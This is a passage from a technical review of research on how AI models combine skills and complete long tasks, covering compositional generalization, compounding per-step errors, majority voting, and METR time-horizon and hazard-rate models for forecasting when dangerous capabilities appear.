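Okawa and colleagues compare their method to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, and warn against applying the results directly to large models. The biggest difference for dangerous abilities is probably that shape, colour and size are separable by design, while planning and persuasion may overlap. Both of these skills plausibly depend on predicting how other people will react, so a model that gets better at this could improve at both together. No single late skill would then delay the combined ability, and progress on one skill would be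 some guide to progress on the other.

### Abilities that ordinary requests did not reveal

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, studied when a combined ability appears. They trained generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 updates, while others failed throughout. The researchers also tried changing the generator's internal activity directly and exaggerating the blue in the request. Each method worked in all five runs from about 6,000 updates onwards, but not much earlier.

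So the combined ability still arrived suddenly, but up to a quarter earlier in training than an ordinary test would have found it. In some runs, an ordinary test would have missed it. In a version of the experiment that used faces, the generator did not learn to draw women in hats on request in 2 million updates, but it drew them when Park and colleagues altered its internal activity. A safety test that relies on plain requests could miss an ability in the same way.

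The order in which skills arrive is easier to explain. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, replaced the pictures with points in space and gave each of s concepts its own direction. In their simplest network, the remaining error on concept i shrinks in proportion to e^(−aᵢt), where

aᵢ = σᵢ² + μᵢ²/s

Here μᵢ is the strength of the concept's signal, such as the contrast between red and blue, and σᵢ is how much its examples vary. When the examples vary little, doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast.

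In deeper networks, the output for a new combination first moved towards the right answer, then turned back towards a familiar example, and later recovered. Yang and colleagues predicted that accuracy on unseen combinations could rise, fall and rise again, and they found this in a diffusion model. A weak version of an ability can therefore appear and fade before the full ability develops, so its disappearance is not good evidence that the danger has passed.

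With other data, abilities develop more gradually. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained generators on artificial sentences with nested rules, in which small units form larger ones. If each unit can be written in m interchangeable ways, the number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grows as m^(ℓ+1), so each level needs about m times as much data as the one below. Generators trained on real text and photographs likewise became coherent over short distances first and longer ones later, which makes a weak version of the ability easy to see before the full one develops.

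### Having the skills without combining them

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with shapes on several kinds of generator. The table gives the percentage of pictures with every attribute right.

| Generator | How it received requests | Familiar combinations | One attribute changed | Two attributes changed |
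|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, a diffusion model | Exact value of each attribute | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| DiT | Text that sometimes left attributes out | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT, which builds pictures from a fixed set of tokens | Exact value of each attribute | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |

MaskGIT drew the hardest new combination correctly only 0.7% of the time. The rate would be 63% if it got each attribute right 85.6% of the time, independently. Longer training and larger networks did not help. Farid and colleagues trace the difference mainly to whether a generator predicts continuous values or picks from a list of tokens, but they can only speculate about why this matters. They also found that DiT learned new combinations gradually with one way of encoding pictures and more abruptly with another, but ended up about equally good with both. The number of attributes was the same in both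 cases, so it cannot explain why one rise was more abrupt.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested independence more directly in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained a generator on size, position, shape and colour, then asked for a value of one attribute outside the training range.

| Request | Size correct | Position correct | Shape correct | Colour correct |
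|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar size | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar position | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

An unfamiliar size did not impair the other skills, which is what the product formula assumes. But an unfamiliar position also impaired shape and size, so even these simple skills were not fully separate.

With a fixed number of training pictures, Sethi and colleagues got better results from showing more combinations than from showing more examples of each combination. Shape and number of objects were an exception. After training on three quarters of the combinations, the generator was perfect on those, but on the rest it got the shape right 10% of the time and the number 46% of the time. Scoring errors may explain part of this failure, because most of its pictures contained touching objects that the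 software counted as one.

*UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes GenEval2, a newer test for larger image models. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements from 3 to 10. One of the hardest prompts is "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". Accuracy generally falls as requirements are added. *EPIC* (2026) adds software around the model that checks each requirement separately and rewrites the prompt when a picture fails. This raised the share of fully correct pictures from 34% to 71% without any new training. If the requirements succeeded independently and equally often, the success rate on each would have risen from about 84% to 95%.

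Language models show a similar gap. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined school maths problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most models solved fewer pairs than the product of their accuracies on the single problems would predict, and the shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger for cheap models than for expensive ones from the same family. Models often solved the first problem and then made a mistake in the second that they would not have made if given the second alone. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the difficulty came mostly from having to use the earlier answer. In *APIFlow-Bench*, however, agents did better on long chains of software requests than the product would predict, so the formula has no consistent bias that a forecaster could correct for.

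Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for models that could solve every step of a problem but not the whole problem. They tested six models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 354 harder maths problems that another AI had split into steps. For 33–48% of the problems, a model solved each step on its own at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the list of steps and all their answers. After removing likely grading errors, the range was 24–37%.

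These percentages probably overstate how common the failure is. The researchers had selected problems on which one of the smaller models solved the parts but not the whole, and some lists left out a necessary step. When they rechecked 18 apparent cases by hand, a different small model solved 16 of them when given the answers to the steps. But in at least one clear case, the model Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times, even when given both answers. A larger model succeeded six times.

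Wang and colleagues also left the final step, which joins the others, out of the separate tests because its answer would have given away the solution. One can therefore keep the product formula by counting the joining of steps as a further skill. But an evaluator who tests hacking, planning and persuasion separately doesn't measure that skill. If it develops more slowly than the others, good scores on them will be of little use in predicting when the whole task becomes possible.

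## Adding numbers for thousands of steps without a mistake

A model can fail at a long task because it didn't work out which steps to take or because it made a slip while carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues built a test in which only slips are possible. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "doubt" is worth −64 and "alone" is worth 46, the totals after those two words are −64 and −18.

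The researchers distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). In their test, the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge, so a wrong total is a failure of execution. They wanted to respond to the claim that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, give only an "illusion of thinking" because they fail when a puzzle gets longer. Execution also matters for misuse, because an attacker who gives an AI a complete plan still needs it to carry out every step.

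### From accuracy per step to number of steps

By the formula pⁿ, the chance of H correct steps in a row is pᴴ. To find how many steps a model can complete with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms. This gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, ln(s) is −0.693. If p is 0.99, ln(p) is −0.01005 and H is about 69.

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
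|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the number of steps at which the success rate falls to 50% is about 0.693/(1 − p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth, by raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% for example, therefore lets the model complete about ten times as many steps. The same improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues call diminishing returns an illusion.

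H also makes it easier to see progress when the success rate is near zero. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% increases success on a 1,000-step task only from 0.004% to 0.7%, but it doubles H from 69 to 138.

### How far the models got

The researchers first tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would give the same result. Some of the failures were formatting mistakes, which affected around a tenth of samples for most models.

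Larger models worked accurately for more steps, with no sign that the gains were shrinking, although the task needs no knowledge that a small model lacks. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each was tested separately. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. As with the maths problems that Wang and colleagues split into steps, good scores on the parts did not guarantee success at combining them.

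Reasoning made a much bigger difference. In a second experiment, the model received a whole list of words at once and had to give only the final total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle four words, while its reasoning version, R1, could handle over 100. The table gives the longest list that each of four leading reasoning models of 2025 could add with at least 80% accuracy. The other two columns show what the formula implies if the error rate is constant.

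| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step | Implied success on 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 | 81% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 | 36% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 2% |

On single steps, all four would score between 99.8% and 99.99%, too close for most tests to distinguish, but on 2,000 steps they range from near failure to fairly reliable success. The implied error rates are rough, because a model can add a list in any order and two mistakes can cancel out. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and again found that models needed reasoning to get beyond the first few steps.

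### Errors that breed errors

In the turn-by-turn test, models became less accurate as a run went on. The cause could have been the longer conversation or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier mistakes were not counted again.

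With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. But planting errors in the history made all of these models less accurate, even the largest, and accuracy fell further with more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes probably continues with more.

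Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3. With reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, and asking Gemma 3 to think step by step did not remove the effect. Deleting old turns from the conversation helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on them.

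The fix may not carry over to other tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science and code along with one or two incorrect solutions. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it still fell substantially when the researchers told the models that the solution was wrong. On one set of competition problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. A full page of faulty reasoning is probably harder to ignore than a wrong total, and the strongest models seem to be the least affected by it.

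Self-conditioning means that steps are not independent, but it does not make pⁿ too optimistic. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of success depends only on how accurate the model is when it has made no mistakes so far. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time until its first mistake and 10% of the time afterwards. It completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. Its average accuracy over all steps in all runs is only 95.7%, though, and raising that to the hundredth power gives 1%. An evaluator who used the average would greatly underestimate the model. Self-conditioning also can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, because that score depends only on when the first mistake occurs.

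Self-conditioning matters more where a model could recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent in a simulated online shop kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, since it is often unclear whether a given step in such a task was wrong.

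### Early steps that get harder in a longer task

A different failure of independence does make pⁿ too high. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The 24-step problems were the first half of the 48-step problems. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

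Zhao's figures imply that the model completed all 48 steps in at most 22% of runs. Its 87% success rate on 24 steps would imply 76% on 48 if the two halves were independent and equally hard. The model completed even the first half of the long problems only 72% of the time. Most of the extra errors in that half came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers from the same lists made little difference to this model. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between 24-step problems and the first half of 48-step problems was twice as large, and longer lists explained about half of it.

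The parts of a step can also fail in different ways. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 ledger records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one and flag any code it had seen before. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, but after step 200 its error rate on repeated codes rose from 0.2% to about 1%. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, but there was no clear effect on the sums.

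Serval also planted an error by setting the counter 10 too high. The model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true value came before each record, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should compare a result with what short tasks predict before calling it a long-task failure. They divide the success rate predicted from short stages by the actual rate and take the logarithm, so zero means the prediction was correct. For Zhao's 48-step problems, the result would be at least ln(0.76/0.22), or about 1.2. This number measures the size of the mismatch, but finding the cause takes an experiment like Zhao's or Serval's.

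### Correcting errors by voting

MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi system from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoids long histories by giving each copy of the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, it samples answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that voting picks the right move is therefore

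1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing s moves is this number to the power s. The table applies the formula to the 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle, for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per move | Errors per move after voting | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of solving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
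| 2 | 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 997 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

With three times as much computing, the same model goes from certain failure to almost certain success. Each additional vote by which the winning answer must lead cuts errors by another factor of about 1,000, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. MAKER used a lead of three votes with GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap non-reasoning model with an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, and made no mistakes in the entire puzzle.

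The calculation holds only if the right answer is more common than the wrong one and errors in different votes are independent. The errors were roughly independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. MAKER also discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come with mistakes that several votes shared. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

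Voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running total with Gemma 3. One likely reason is that all the votes drew on the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes.

### Moves on which voting fails

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They too put the strategy in the prompt and had the model make each move separately. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

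| Model | Pieces per side (moves) | One answer per move | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14 (224) | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 (255) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 (288) | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 (323) | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 (255) | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 (288) | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never the shorter 255-move one. The 255-move puzzle contains a few positions in which GPT-5.2 is wrong more than half the time, and voting makes a wrong answer even more likely in those positions. If the right answer gets 40% of votes, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right one only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. The hard positions differed between models, so a mixture of models might get past some of them.

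Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, has the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagree. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model gets a chance to revise it. LEAD raised GPT-5.2's score on the 255-move puzzle from 0% to 100% with no new training. An evaluator who had tried only voting would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

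Outsiders could discover such a method after a model's release, the case Shah and colleagues single out. Voting also happens before the system acts, so it can prevent irreversible mistakes. But a network intruder has no ready-made strategy or exact description of every position, and voting helps less when nobody knows in advance how to divide the task into steps or how to tell whether two answers count as the same.

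### Longer runs in 2026

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether the model gpt-oss-120b could carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code, without a mistake. The model had to call software tools 196 times in order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, it would succeed 14% of the time. On one company's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs there never produced an answer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, but some were abandoned development runs, so the true rate is uncertain.

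Success depended heavily on whether the software fed the model's earlier reasoning back to it on each turn. Without that reasoning, the same model usually started looping or stopped within the first 24 calls. But in Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 did well even though the software deleted its earlier reasoning, so there is no general rule about what a model needs to keep.

Newer models handle running totals well. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave three of them up to 320 changes to add in order. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors, and GPT-5.6 Terra was right 95% of the time, and its accuracy did not collapse at the longest lengths. Models had more trouble with long deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports that eight leading models fell towards chance on proofs that needed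 more than ten steps, mostly because they increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved.

Dai and Fan also found a task on which performance falls far more sharply than pⁿ predicts. They gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. The typical model counted correctly up to about 50 items, and none got beyond 627. Claude Sonnet 5, which could add 320 changes without error, miscounted at 89 items. Reasoning did not raise the typical limit, perhaps because a written partial count doesn't show which of the identical items the model had reached.

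If errors occurred at a constant rate per item, a row would have to become about seven times longer for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In Dai and Fan's tests, accuracy typically fell that far when the row grew by only about a tenth of the model's limit. The models were almost always right just below the limit, so the collapse was hard to predict from their error rates on shorter rows. If a dangerous task depends on a limit of this kind, success could go from rare to routine as models improve, once a new model's limit exceeds the length of the task, even if the limit has been rising slowly.

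## Software tasks of increasing length and the rate of failure

Unlike a running total, most real work has no list of steps that are easy to count, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers can use time horizons to estimate how long AI takes to go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always completing it.

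### How METR measures a time horizon

The test suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions, such as to train a classifier, and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task, but that METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. Long tasks are the worst affected, with human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

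An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, with software tools and the same instructions. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A network intrusion is similar in that respect but messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse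 on messy work.

### The trend up to late 2026

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

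The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its horizon estimates for recent models by up to a quarter.

Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how hard it was to keep up with this growth. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had come out with about five.

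The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, when METR changed its tasks and testing software. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. An early version of Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was at the limit of what the task suite could measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable.

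METR has since replaced the plot with a new version, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

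Each of these horizons applies to a particular kind of work. METR (2026) notes that horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Estimating when AI will gain a dangerous ability therefore requires a horizon for that kind of task, which researchers now have for cyberattacks.

### A constant rate of failure

The horizon is a single point on a curve, and how fast success rises on a given task depends on the shape of the rest of that curve. METR chose its curve because it fits the data reasonably well, and did not derive it from a theory of why agents fail.

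Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a theory. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. The chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive element:

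P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is pⁿ with n counting minutes instead of steps, so the relation H = ln(s)/ln(p) from the running-total test gives the other horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

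The theory is appealing because a long task would have a constant hazard if it were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks are like this, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes. A constant hazard would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both. But Ord found that human success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard allows. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

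### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tested the theory by fitting a curve that allows the hazard to change. In the Weibull formula, which engineers use for parts that wear out,

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard stays constant during a task if the shape parameter k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, the hazard per minute drops by about 24% with each doubling of the time worked.

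Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. The effect is stronger in people, perhaps because they correct more of their errors. Newer models had a much lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear trend. Hamilton warned that the estimates rest on limited data and that task length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's results.

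Ord changed position within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model and about 0.6 for most.

However, the Weibull curve fit Hamilton's data better than METR's curve for only seven of 14 language models, and METR's fit better for the other seven. The two curves are almost identical where success is between 20% and 80%, but differ widely outside that range. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and it isn't clear from the data which is right. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes with a constant hazard and 50 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken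 tasks could distort the result.

Failures on very short tasks also affect the curve at the long end. METR reported in a March 2026 note that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and that these failures flatten the whole curve it fits. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results looked better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A few odd failures on easy tasks would also look like a hazard that starts high and then falls.

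### How long a rise takes

These curves can be used to calculate how long the success rate on one fixed task takes to rise. The figures in this part are new calculations from the curves; METR, Ord and Hamilton did not report them. The calculations assume that a model with twice its predecessor's horizon does as well on a task as the predecessor did on a task half as long.

With a constant hazard, the ratio of task length to horizon, t/h, equals log₂(1/P), where P is the probability of success. The task is 3.32 times as long as the horizon at 10% success and 0.152 times as long at 90%. For success on the same task to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon must therefore grow by a factor of about 22 (3.32/0.152). That is 4.5 doublings, which take 19 months at 131 days each. Under the Weibull curve, the number of doublings is divided by k, so the same rise needs 7.4 doublings when k is 0.6.

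The table shows success on a 16-hour task as the horizon grows. METR's curve uses a β of 0.84, the value implied by METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 when every model has the same slope. METR found that this shared-slope version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

| 50% time horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 9% |
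| 2 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 15% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 64 hours | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 128 hours | 92% | 82% | 85% |

A constant hazard gives the steepest rise of the three, but the success rate still takes about four months to go from 6% to 25% and about four more to reach 50%.

The columns differ most at the top of the table, where success is rare. With a constant hazard, each doubling of the horizon changes the success rate to its square root, so a rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand after one doubling and about 3% after two. Under METR's curve, each doubling multiplies a very small success rate by only about 1.8.

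| Curve | From one in a million to one in a hundred | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.6 doublings (7 months) | 4.5 doublings (19 months) |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.6 doublings (11 months) | 7.4 doublings (32 months) |
| METR's curve, β = 0.84 | 15.8 doublings (68 months) | 7.5 doublings (32 months) |

The constant-hazard rise from 10% to 90% takes 13 months at the pace of 89 days per doubling seen since 2024, and 29 months at the long-run pace of 196 days. An item-response reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well, so the pace could increase during the rise.

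Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models should pass quickly from failure to success on tasks in the flat range, and the fast growth in horizons there may be a poor guide to growth on longer tasks.

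The slow part of the rise in success rate gives limited early warning. Someone who attempts a task six times has an even chance of seeing at least one success only when the success rate reaches about 11%. With a constant hazard, the rate could have been one in a million less than a year earlier. The slow rise over the next 19 months is useful to a developer who is concerned only about reliable success. It is less useful if one success in ten is already dangerous, as it is when an attacker can simply try again. Ordinary use could reveal the ability sooner than a test, because millions of people may make more attempts than any evaluator can, but only if somebody notices the rare success.

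### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the average between them

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which the analysis above ignores. Ord mentions this problem in a footnote to his first essay. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging them makes the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant in every task.

Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. On very short tasks, its average hazard is about 0.74 per hour. On very long tasks, almost all of its successes come from the easier half, so its hazard appears to be about 0.09 per hour. The hazard seems to fall eightfold, even though the model never becomes more reliable as it works.

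Zhao proved that one success rate per task length can never rule out this explanation. Whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces METR's curve exactly, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The same is true of Hamilton's curve when k is below 1. Ord therefore gave up the constant hazard on evidence that was compatible with it. The agreement between models that persuaded Ord doesn't rule out a constant hazard either, because every model attempted much the same mixture of easy and hard tasks.

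Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a task twice as to complete an equally hard task of twice the length, because both require surviving the same number of minutes. If two successes are more common than one success at the longer task, k for a single task is above 1. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which METR's agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. This length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter.

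Zhao's own estimates point the same way. Across the 20 models in METR's newer data, the median corresponds to a k of about 1.5. No model's interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any of the many versions of the analysis that Zhao counts as formal evidence. The main version also excluded a constant hazard for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, but that result held for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

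A k above 1 can arise even if agents don't tire and their errors don't accumulate. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, the same early steps became harder when they were part of a longer task, which would also raise k. The cause makes little difference to how fast the success rate rises. If k for a single task is 1.5, going from 10% to 90% success takes 3 doublings, or 13 months, instead of the 32 months that Hamilton's average curve implies. Success rates on different tasks start rising at different times, so their average rises slowly even when each one rises fast. Because a dangerous act is a single task, the average curve is likely to understate how suddenly agents become able to carry it out.

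Hard tasks pull down a model's average success rate, so the task length at which it succeeds on 80% of all attempts is shorter than the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. According to the item-response reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. A model could therefore be dependable at a particular hour-long task even if its published 80% horizon is only a few minutes.

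### Tasks that a model never completes

A more basic objection is that many failures may come from missing skills rather than slips. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however carefully it works, so a hazard per minute is the wrong way to describe such failures.

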